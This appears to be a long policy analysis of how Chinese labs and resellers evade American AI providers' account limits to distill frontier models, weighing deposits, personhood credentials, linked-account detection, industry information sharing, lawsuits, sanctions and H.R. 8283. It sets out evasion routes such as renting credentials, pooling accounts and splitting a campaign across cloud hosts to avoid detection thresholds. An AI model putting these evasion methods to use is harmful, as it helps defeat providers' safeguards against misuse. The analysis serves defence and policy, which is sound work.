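Requiring a deposit that customers forfeit if they are banned would raise the cost of misuse. An honest customer would only lose the use of the money temporarily, but an operator of many accounts would lose, on average, the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a pooled Claude Max account earns $920 a month and Anthropic bans half of such accounts each month, the deposit would have to exceed $1,840 to cancel the profit, more than nine times the price of the plan. At that level, 24,000 accounts would tie up $44 million, which even a large lab would notice. But few students or hobbyists could pay that much, and customers banned by mistake would lose their money.

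Friedman and Resnick found the same difficulty with entry fees in general. A fee that matters to the wealthy excludes the poor, and the best compromise often excludes some honest people and fails to deter the richest cheats. In their example, a wealthy player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. Fees and deposits would hurt a reseller who works on a thin margin more than a lab that treats them as a research expense.

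Proof of work makes a computer solve a puzzle before it gets an account or an answer. According to Maleki and colleagues, Laurie and Clayton concluded that such puzzles would not stop spam. Spammers could use large numbers of hijacked machines, and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden honest senders. The method is even less suited to limiting AI use, because a lab that trains large models has far more computing power than the customers the limits are meant to protect.

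Proof of stake requires participants to lock up money. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the cost of maintaining the influence of s participants over T periods. If people can divide a resource, move it between identities and reuse it, they pay for it roughly once, however long they continue. For the cost to grow with both s and T, each identity must use up a new resource in every period, and nobody can be able to transfer or save that resource. A refundable deposit of $50 on each of 1,000 accounts ties up $50,000, which the operator gets back unless the provider bans the accounts. A fee of $50 a month on the same accounts costs the operator $600,000 a year, but an honest customer with one account also pays $600 a year.

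### Limits that grow with an account's history

Raising limits only as an account ages makes new users wait instead of charging them a fee, but an operator can age any number of accounts at the same time. Someone who opens 1,000 accounts today will have 1,000 month-old accounts in a month. Requiring a history of paid use as well is stronger, because the operator then has to spend money on each account.

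Resale weakens this defence because a transfer station has real customers whose requests build up the history of its accounts. Older accounts with higher limits also become more valuable to sell. The method works best against operators who replace banned accounts with new ones, and does little against those with spare accounts, such as the operators who carried Alibaba's traffic.

A provider might also let customers earn trust from one another through ratings or referrals. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric ones are. A symmetric function gives no participant a special position, so an attacker can copy a network of honest ratings with invented accounts and get the same scores. An asymmetric function measures trust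 outward from a chosen starting point, and a provider's own billing records are a good one. Anthropic's promotional credit terms follow this logic by rewarding a referral only when the new person becomes a paying subscriber, not when they start a free trial.

### One credential per person

An identity check that reveals only that the holder is a distinct person would make free tiers and equal shares much safer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes how this could work. An issuer, such as a state that already assigns tax numbers, checks that someone is a real person who has not had a credential from it before, and places one on the person's device. When the holder opens an account, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that it holds a valid credential not yet used at that service. The service learns nothing else about the holder and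 sees only a pseudonym that works there and nowhere else, which it can use to apply a quota or keep out someone it has banned. Neither the issuer nor other services can trace the pseudonym, even if they share records.

Friedman and Resnick had proposed a simpler version, "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. They compared the scheme to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An intermediary checks the name on the outside, confirms that the person has not applied before, and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter inside that carries the new pseudonym, so the intermediary never sees the pseudonym.

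Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person online. If an AI company accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could hold up to five accounts. A per-person cap of L would become 5L at worst, which is still far better than no limit on accounts.

A rich attacker would then need real people, and new ones after each ban. But people can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" where people pass the check and hand over the account. They propose that credentials expire or that holders pass the check again at intervals. Maleki and colleagues similarly say that World ID, the credential from the Worldcoin project, and Privacy Pass, whose anonymous tokens can carry a quota for each user, offer protection only while nobody can resell or share a credential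 or get software to produce one. Renting a credential for $30 a month would cost only about 3 percent of the $920 that a pooled subscription can earn.

These credentials protect privacy by showing only that the holder is a real person, which also makes them unsuitable for enforcing bans. They can't show whether the holder lives in Shanghai or works for a lab that Anthropic has barred. A holder could add a separate proof of residence, but much of the evasion involves companies, and a lab that wanted more accounts could ask its employees, who are all real people, to open them.

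### Making each account worth less

A provider can lower the value of an account without knowing who holds it. Smaller credits and metered plans make an account less valuable to people trying to save money. Providers can also try to lower its value through contract terms. For example, Anthropic's promotional credit has no cash value and is not transferable, but a transfer station can sell the answers that the credit buys without transferring the credit itself.

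To limit distillation, a provider can reduce what a competitor learns from each answer, for example by returning a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. This works the same way however much money the attacker has, and it also makes the reseller's product worse, but experiments are needed to measure how much it slows a competitor. The service also becomes less useful to honest customers, particularly those who read the reasoning to check the answer.

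Fully proportional prices would remove most of the reseller's discount, leaving stolen accounts as the main cheap supply. Resale to people with no lawful access would continue. In the derivation's terms, a barred customer receives f(r) = 0 under their own name at any price, so any false name that works is worth having. Proportional prices also wouldn't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because a single account at full price is enough.

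## The case for detecting linked accounts and sharing the evidence

A lab that can rent real people's identities and pay full price can get past both customer checks and proportional pricing. Supporters of detection assume that such a buyer will always find more accounts, so they look at how the accounts behave. One operator still has to pay for them all, divide the work among them and collect the answers. A provider can detect signs of this coordination without knowing anyone's name.

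A provider that finds all of an operator's linked accounts can ban or cap them together, whereas banning them one at a time gives the operator time to replace each one. Detecting links does little against someone who needs only one account, because there are no others to link it to.

### Four kinds of signal

In its June 2026 report, CNAS sorted the evidence into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals come from a customer's prompts and the model's responses, such as thousands of requests to grade another model's work. Identity signals include an account's email address, API key, payment method and age. Network signals show where a request comes from, such as whether its internet address belongs to a home or an office and whether it fits the billing address. Behavioural signals build up over time and include the volume of requests, the same template appearing in many accounts, and a quick move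 to each newly released model.

The companies between a Chinese lab and an American model see different parts of this evidence:

| Company | What it can see | What limits its use of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as Anthropic, on its own API | All four kinds of signal | It may see little or nothing of its models' use on other companies' clouds |
| Cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft | All four kinds, for the models it serves | It has made privacy promises to customers and loses less when a lab copies a model |
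| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | Records that connect requests to its customers | It earns money from volume and has no duty to share the records |
| Transfer station | Prompts, identities and network addresses if it forwards requests, but little if it only resells logins | Its business depends on hiding them |

A routing service, like a transfer station, may give the model's host its own credentials and network address instead of the customer's. A lab can also run routing software on its own machines, so that no outside company has records of the routing. But the host always receives the prompt, because the model can't answer without it.

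### Linking accounts to one operator

Many linking methods start with a graph in which points are accounts and lines join accounts that share something, such as a payment card or a device. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a device with C, all three fall into one group even though A and C share nothing. The provider has to weight the lines, because a shared card is strong evidence and a shared university network is almost none. Without weights, one busy network could put thousands of unrelated accounts in the same group.

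Activity times can link accounts that share no card or device. Suppose two customers are each active for 144 random minutes a day, a tenth of the day. They would overlap for about 14 minutes by chance, so a pair that overlaps for 120 minutes day after day probably has one operator. But if both customers work the same eight-hour day, they would overlap for about 43 minutes by chance, so a provider has to judge each pair against customers who keep similar hours. It also has to look for groups of accounts, not just pairs, because 100,000 accounts make 5 billion pairs, and a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur in about 5,000 of them.

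Similar prompts can also link accounts. Software can strip out the parts that change, such as names and numbers, and count how many accounts send the same remaining text. This would reveal repeated requests like the data-analysis prompts that Anthropic described in February.

Researchers use similar methods to find coordinated propaganda. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of discussions on the messaging service Telegram, reviews work that links accounts posting the same web addresses within a short time. According to the study, language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. A provider can instead compare the meaning of prompts, which is harder to disguise than their wording. A lab that wants training data on legal reasoning has to keep asking for legal reasoning, although law firms ask for it too.

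A method from cryptocurrency research compares whole patterns of activity. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) turns each account's activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain, into a sequence of symbols and measures how well two sequences compress together. If C is the size of a compressed record, the distance between records x and y is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

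Suppose two records compress to 100 and 110 kilobytes. If the same software produced both, they might compress together to 120 kilobytes, a distance of 0.18. If they were unrelated, they might compress together to 205 kilobytes, a distance of 0.95. The method could find likely Sybil accounts that had no financial link to any known group. It also worked on behaviour from later in the same campaign, though its ten closest matches then missed more of the group. Transfer stations would be harder to analyse this way, because many different people write the requests that pass through each account.

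### Fake accounts on social networks

Much of the theory behind these methods comes from research on social networks. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and make them friends with one another, but a friendship with a real user needs that user's consent. If real users rarely accept strangers, the fake accounts will have few ties to real users.

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses friendships between accounts to limit how many fakes can pass as real. Each account follows random routes along friendships, and one user accepts another when their routes cross. Honest users' routes rarely enter the cluster of fakes, and only a limited number of distinct routes can leave it through each tie to a real user. In a network of a million users, an attacker could get about 2,000 fakes accepted for each such tie. *ZAPs* (2026), a paper on distributing rewards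 to cryptocurrency users, links accounts by tracing which account first funded each of the others.

SybilRank, a 2012 system by Qiang Cao and colleagues, ranks accounts so that staff can check the most suspicious first. It gives trust to a few accounts that staff know to be real, then repeatedly divides each account's trust equally among its friends. It stops before trust has spread evenly through the network, then divides each account's trust by its number of friends.

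Suppose 10,000 real users have 100 friendships each, and 1,000 of those million friendships lead to fakes. Each step of SybilRank passes about 0.1 percent of the real users' trust to the fakes, or about 1.4 percent over 14 steps. If 50,000 friendships lead to fakes, up to half the trust could leak, and the ranking would do a poor job of separating real users from fakes. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most suspicious were fake.

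Both methods depend on fake accounts having few ties to real users, so they fail if users accept strangers freely or if an attacker buys or steals accounts that already have real friends. Zhi Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, generally mixed in with normal users instead of forming close clusters.

Later methods therefore add other evidence. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that look for clusters of fake accounts by analyzing the ties between accounts together with their text. Another system looks for sudden changes in writing style, which may mean that someone has sold the account. An AI provider could use the same idea to look for accounts that merchants have bought for transfer stations.

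An AI provider has to build its graph of accounts from shared cards, devices and behaviour, because its customers don't have lists of friends. A tie to a banned account in this graph is evidence against the customer, whereas a tie to a real user in a social network is evidence that an account is real. The method therefore assumes that honest strangers rarely share cards, devices or behaviour, which is often wrong for universities and for agencies that manage accounts for clients.

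An operator can also avoid shared details, but this requires a separate card and connection for each account. A transfer station's accounts can be hard to tell from genuine ones because much of their traffic comes from real students and programmers.

### The September 2026 advisory

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American AI companies. The first is to detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, much as CNAS proposed. The agencies single out subscriptions with far more use than is normal for their price, new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These signs fit resellers of flat-price plans, but some honest programmers also use their full allowance.

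The second recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful to them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the changes: shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning steps, and variations in style. The agencies advise companies to keep these changes secret from suspects, who would otherwise switch to another route, but to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

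The advisory also reports that the labs have systems for checking the quality of what they collect, so they may notice anyway. A provider that uses this method against a transfer station would also give the station's ordinary customers worse answers. An outsider testing the station could wrongly conclude that a reseller had switched to a cheaper model.

SecureWorld points out that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are worse. Customers can appeal the mistaken loss of an account, but they can't contest a change to their answers that they don't know about. Secret changes are therefore hard to justify unless the evidence against an account is already strong.

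The third recommendation is for model providers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare their evidence. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would organize this or what legal protection the companies would need.

### Why no company sees a whole campaign

A lab can use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time. Suppose each company investigates a prompt template once it appears 10,000 times a day. If a campaign split 24,000 copies a day evenly among the three, each company would receive only 8,000, and none would investigate.

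Cloud companies' privacy promises make it harder to add up the total. Amazon promises not to share users' inputs or a model's answers with the model's developer. Honest customers have good reason to want this, especially if they compete with the developer. CNAS says such commitments may also limit how a cloud company uses the information internally, and that different teams may each hold part of the evidence. Cloud companies also have less incentive to look, because they earn money from hosting many models, including open ones from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

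The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law, restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. It allows disclosures that protect a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says its application to sharing across an industry is unsettled. The act is stricter about the content of communications than about other customer records, which providers may generally give to anyone except a government body. It is therefore a greater obstacle to sharing prompts, or to sending customer records to the NSA, than to warning another company about a suspicious payment card. Contracts and other privacy laws may still prevent such a warning.

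Sharing evidence also creates an antitrust risk, because companies that share a list of suspects could jointly refuse to serve them, and some of the suspects are their competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust law. CNAS argues that distillation doesn't fit that framework neatly, because the labs doing it abuse a commercial service without using malware or breaking into a network.

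The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, according to ProMarket.

Commentators disagree about how much antitrust law prevents AI companies from cooperating. An article in Lawfare argues that the perception of antitrust risk can be enough to stop cautious companies. But Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that leading AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several of them already share evidence about distillation, which gives his view some support.

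### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Some AI companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats such as unauthorized access, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. That restriction should ease some antitrust worries, because it bars a company from using a rival's information to win customers.

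In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. In June, the Forum's director told Congress that all six members, which now include Amazon and Meta, had joined the information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He still asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes only in general terms what members have exchanged, such as collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The Forum also plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

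CNAS wants the Forum to add xAI, which was not a member in June, and to let American routing services such as OpenRouter take part for this purpose. These services hold the records that would connect a request to a customer. They depend on access to American models, so they have a reason to cooperate.

CNAS proposes that AI companies share evidence through a database modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove it quickly. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or a text. Two AI companies could compare hashes to find out whether they had both received the same suspicious prompt, without showing each other the prompt.

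Sharing hashes works better against terrorist propaganda than against distillation. The same video often circulates in many copies, and one copy is enough to justify removing it. Distillation prompts come in thousands of variations, and changing one word gives a completely different result with an ordinary hash. The companies would need to use hashes that are similar for similar texts, or remove the parts of the prompts that vary and hash the remaining template. Even then, a match would show only that two customers had asked similar questions, so the companies would also need to compare request volumes and account details.

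CNAS also recommends that the Justice Department and the FTC confirm in joint guidance that companies may exchange signals that don't include content. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would go further. According to Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), it would give AI developers an affirmative defence if they cooperate in good faith on a covered security risk. Developers could still face lawsuits, in which they would have to prove that they met the bill's conditions. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, these conditions include written notice to the Justice Department and limits on how companies use the information, and courts could stop conduct that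 harms competition.

Intelligence agencies may know who is behind an account when the provider doesn't. In April the White House promised to share information about distillation with American AI companies, according to the trade magazine Security Management. But the Center for Data Innovation says existing law provides no systematic way to do this. CNAS suggests building on the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already shares mostly unclassified intelligence with defence companies, and sponsoring security clearances for a few staff at AI and cloud companies.

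### Mixed traffic and customers' data

CNAS concludes that hosts can't reliably distinguish a transfer station's mixed traffic from normal use. When a provider links the accounts in a station's pool, it also gathers evidence about many people who have nothing to do with distillation, and sharing that evidence spreads their data to more companies.

Supporters of detection reply that hosts can still read the prompts. This is of limited help because every common method of distillation also has harmless uses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation* (2026). For example, a teacher may ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a software company may ask one model to grade another.

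A stronger reply is that a provider often doesn't need to separate the lab from the other customers. Resale and access from a barred country already break the rules, so a provider that has found a transfer station's pool of accounts can ban all of it. Identifying the lab's requests matters for accusing that lab publicly or for sanctions. An honest agency or routing service may have similar traffic, so the provider still needs evidence that the pool belongs to an unauthorized reseller.

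To protect privacy, CNAS proposes sharing only account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, and leaving out personal information about legitimate users. But hashing protects some data poorly. If a thief knows which bank issued a 16-digit card, only about a billion card numbers are possible, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret. Hashes that preserve similarity between prompts also reveal more than ordinary hashes about what the customer wrote.

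Sharing can also spread mistakes. If every company acted on the same list, a customer whom one company wrongly suspected could lose access to all the leading models. Companies could reduce that risk by treating a shared signal as a reason to investigate, making their own decisions and removing old entries. Sharing is easiest to justify for the payment and network details of a pool of accounts that one company has already investigated and banned. Sharing prompts, even hashed ones, needs stronger justification because they can contain a customer's private work.

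## The case for punishing resellers, and the case that limits cannot hold

A provider can close the reseller accounts it finds, but it can't arrest resellers or freeze their money, as governments can. Courts can also order web companies to take down resellers' sites. Advocates of enforcement want to use these powers because thousands of evaders depend on far fewer resellers. Sceptics expect new resellers to replace the old ones for as long as people in China will pay for American models.

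### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Many resellers work openly. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. They argue that Washington already has the tools to go after such sellers.

Some of the servers are in places where American pressure might work better than in Beijing. CNAS scanned the internet for two programs that transfer stations commonly run and found a disproportionate number of copies in Hong Kong and Singapore. The scan counted servers, not customers, so it doesn't show how much of the trade passes through either place. Prosecutors in Singapore's chip cases charged firms with making false statements to suppliers. A reseller who registers accounts under false names also deceives a supplier, so similar charges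 might be possible in Singapore.

CNAS thinks American prosecutors could use at least two laws. The wire fraud statute makes it a crime to use electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Handling the proceeds of these crimes could also be money laundering.

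The case is strongest against resellers who use stolen keys or cards. It is weaker against someone who buys a $200 subscription under their own name and shares it, because sharing breaks the provider's contract but may involve no lie. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that people who obtain information they are allowed to see don't exceed their authorized access merely because they use it for a forbidden purpose.

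In the best-documented lawsuit, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 over a group it calls Storm-2139. The group used keys stolen from paying customers to resell access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

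The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation, and some members then began blaming one another. By late February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. Within about two months, the suit had identified people who had been anonymous and damaged their business. Arresting people or collecting damages in four countries is much harder, and Microsoft had announced no arrests or damages by then.

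A company can also sue account sellers whose identities it doesn't know. The law blog internetcases describes a Microsoft suit against four unidentified people, two of whom had allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent customer organizations to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy. They allegedly sold the certificates to criminals who used them to disguise malware. Microsoft sued under racketeering, computer-crime and trademark law, and the court ordered the domain registrar to block access to the offending web address.

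Court orders like these work best when a business relies on companies that obey American courts. Storm-2139 routed its traffic through Cloudflare, an American firm. Such an order would do less damage to a station that rents its servers in Hong Kong and takes payment through WeChat.

### Export controls and sanctions

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it products covered by the export rules. CNAS wants BIS to list resellers and foreign routing services that have carried distillation traffic, and to refuse licence applications by default.

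A listing is a serious penalty for a company that buys chips, but it might not cut off a reseller's supply, because a reseller mainly needs answers from a model. According to CNAS, BIS does not currently treat cloud computing or access to a model through an API as a "controlled item", so American providers could still be free to answer a listed reseller's requests. The listing would, however, hurt the reseller's reputation and give providers a reason to screen for it.

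In June 2026, export controls cut off Anthropic's most advanced models, a move Masnick (2026) compared to treating AI like weapons. Officials evidently believed they could restrict foreign access to particular models, but they lifted the controls by June 30, so the episode did little to settle whether an answer from a model counts as an export. BIS's November rule on remote access doesn't clearly settle the question either, because its duties apply to chips and large amounts of processing power.

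To avoid the problem, CNAS wants the president to issue an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict dealings with foreigners. Such an order could bar American companies from providing AI services to named resellers and labs, whether or not those services count as exports. It could also authorize blocking sanctions, which freeze a party's property in American hands and forbid Americans to deal with that party. The Treasury applies its own 50 percent rule when enforcing these sanctions.

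CNAS proposes starting with blocking sanctions on resellers and a ban on AI services to the Chinese labs, then blocking the labs too if they continue. But CNAS is inconsistent about how much the order could do. It first says the order gives immediate authority to ban AI services, but later concludes that without the Remote Access Security Act, designations under the order "could not fully prohibit" American companies from processing the requests.

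MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that, in a related case, the State Department sanctioned the business network of an engineer who was convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets and is appealing. Officials had a name and a conviction in that case, whereas most transfer stations are anonymous.

| Tool | What it can do to a reseller | Main weakness |
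|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Lead to arrest and prison | Most operators are abroad, and sharing a paid subscription may not be a crime |
| Civil suit by a provider | Take down websites and help identify operators | It works best against businesses that use American web companies |
| Entity List | Require a licence for controlled products | Cloud services and model answers may not count |
| Ban on services under an emergency order | Forbid American companies to serve named parties | Providers have to recognize the party behind an account |
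| Blocking sanctions | Freeze assets and cut off dollar payments | Many stations take yuan from customers in China |

The Entity List and both forms of sanction work mostly by requiring American companies to refuse named customers. These tools therefore depend on the identity checks and detection methods that resellers already try to defeat.

### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

In the April 23 memorandum, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios committed the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo imposed no penalty. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any.

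According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told its embassies the next day to warn other governments about three Chinese labs, and sent Beijing a formal message. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a White House official in July accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3.

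Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The introduced text, the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), calls a reseller a "fraudulent account network provider" if it is a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts so that people or companies in countries such as China can get around an AI provider's location limits. It exempts services that only help people reach the internet to express themselves freely.

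The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which entities carried out unauthorized distillation and which supplied accounts. BIS and other agencies would then vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, along with affiliates covered by a 50 percent rule. The president could also block their property but would not have to. Just Security defends that discretion because it lets a president offer to withhold sanctions if a lab stops distilling.

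The text is weaker against resellers than its definition suggests. The public list of attackers would name those who carried out or directed distillation, not those who only supplied accounts. The required Entity List vote covers conduct after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 would not trigger it. Blocking sanctions apply only to "entities of concern", which are generally companies based in or controlled from countries such as China, or companies that themselves distill without permission. An independent reseller in Singapore could face the Entity List vote but would probably escape the sanctions.

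The bill's distillation provisions may be too broad. It defines an entity of concern to include any foreign entity that distills an American model without permission, wherever it is based. Read literally, that could cover a European university that trained a small model on a provider's answers in breach of the provider's terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays this kind of criticism. Private companies write their own terms and can change them often, so those terms are an unstable basis for federal penalties. Critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

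The bill does not appear to be law yet. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on November 15. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of that bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Even if H.R. 8283 became law on December 31, the first assessment would not be due until late June 2027, and the Entity List vote would not be due until late July.

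Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. In October lawmakers from both parties proposed a milder bill that would direct federal officials to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

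### Why sceptics expect the trade to survive

Qian argues that each new control has created a business that defeats it. Providers' phone and identity checks, for example, created demand for the phone-number services and brokers that supply transfer stations. Qian compares this with China's internet censorship, which turned the sale of virtual private networks into a thriving industry. In both cases the control made access harder, and people with the right skills earned money by selling ways around it.

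Uren similarly expects resellers to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, because too much money is at stake. He thinks the June export controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of Fable and Mythos, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models.

Current prices don't fit the simplest version of this argument, because customers of transfer stations usually pay far less than lawful customers elsewhere. The controls may have raised resellers' costs, but cheap accounts and other income have more than made up for it. Resellers charge about 14 cents for each dollar Anthropic charges, so enforcement has room to raise their prices sevenfold before they match Anthropic's.

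If prices rose, students and hobbyists would probably leave first, while a well-funded lab would pay. That would be a poor result if the aim is to stop distillation, though the lab's requests would be easier to spot with less ordinary traffic around them.

Qian's second argument is about safety. Because a transfer station hides its customers, someone planning a biological attack could use one to spread the work over several accounts, with each request harmless on its own. Such a person would hide from the provider under any rules, but a large market serving ordinary users makes hiding easier. By this reasoning, giving ordinary people in China lawful access could improve safety by shrinking that market. Such access would also undo much of the restriction that Anthropic wants.

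Sceptics also doubt that either government will act. Transfer stations break Chinese rules too, because AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most go unpunished and that Beijing has little interest in cutting off its developers. She adds that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. That gives operators a reason to stay small, which makes the market harder for American investigators to act against.

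Trade relations with China make it harder for the U.S. government to impose sanctions. In mid-June, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites, the administration planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Five months later, Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions against Chinese labs.

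### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without an account, because its developer publishes the weights. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sceptics conclude that strict limits on closed models achieve little, because they can keep a capability from a determined user only until a downloadable model has it. If open-weight models are six months behind, for example, limiting access to a year-old closed model does almost nothing to keep its capabilities from such a user.

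The argument is strong against permanent limits on a particular model but weaker against short ones, since a few months may be enough for defenders to fix software before attackers have equally good tools. It doesn't apply to rate limits meant to share scarce capacity.

The gap may depend on enforcement, because if distillation helps Chinese labs keep up, stopping it would make the best open-weight models fall further behind. The White House's accusation about Kimi K3, an open-weight model, would support this, but the dates suggest that Fable can't have contributed to most of K3's training. Fable was on sale for a few days in June and again from the start of July, and K3 was out by July 22. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or relied more on earlier Claude models. Kratsios acknowledged in his April memorandum, which Asia Times quotes, that models built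 this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, other labs can learn from it without using an American service. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that penalties on named companies can't easily stop this.

### What each side concedes, and where they disagree

CNAS concedes that operators dissolve and reappear under new names faster than providers can ban their accounts, and that regulators can't control the free routing software that anyone can install. As a partial remedy, it wants BIS to tell providers to look closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a listed one. Just Security concedes that sanctions would burden American cloud companies and raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

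Qian, one of the sceptics, accepts that controls raise the cost of supplying access. Uren thinks action against specific companies is more promising than attacks on the whole market. He cites Anthropic's point that Alibaba has something to lose because its shares are listed in New York and it does business in the United States. An anonymous reseller may have nothing there except its accounts.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about three matters of fact. The first is whether anyone can count the right unit. Under a law against resellers, the unit is the operator. But enforcing a cap on use requires counting the customers behind the operator, and enforcing a ban on a lab requires adding up the lab's use across every station it buys from. Sceptics think the provider will always end up counting accounts instead. Advocates reply that large customers leave enough evidence for investigators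 to group their accounts correctly.

They also disagree about whether investigators can find the owners, whom officials must identify before they can sanction them. Microsoft named four people in a group that had hidden behind online aliases, which supports the advocates. But most of the stations that Zhang and colleagues examined had anonymous operators. The researchers had no power to demand records, so courts could probably identify more of them.

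Bans may reduce use or only move it to another station. If a replacement opens within hours at the same price, punishing one reseller changes little. If operators come to expect punishment, they should charge more for the risk or leave the business. Posted prices are therefore a rough test of which is happening, and checking them doesn't require private records, although sellers can hide an increase by substituting cheaper models.

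## Does counting people instead of applications stop the gaming? The H-1B visa lottery

In 2024 the US government began counting people instead of applications in its H-1B work visa lottery. Officials published figures from before and after the change, so the lottery works as a natural experiment. The number of workers and employers taking part barely changed, while the reward for extra entries disappeared. The case is relevant to AI providers because sceptics doubt that they can ever count the people behind their accounts, and the government had a similar difficulty with the lottery.

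American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign workers for jobs that need at least a bachelor's degree in a particular specialty. Congress caps new visas for most employers at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand is far higher, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), holds a lottery to choose the workers for whom employers may apply. The lottery takes place each March for the fiscal year that begins in October.

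### How one worker came to have ten chances

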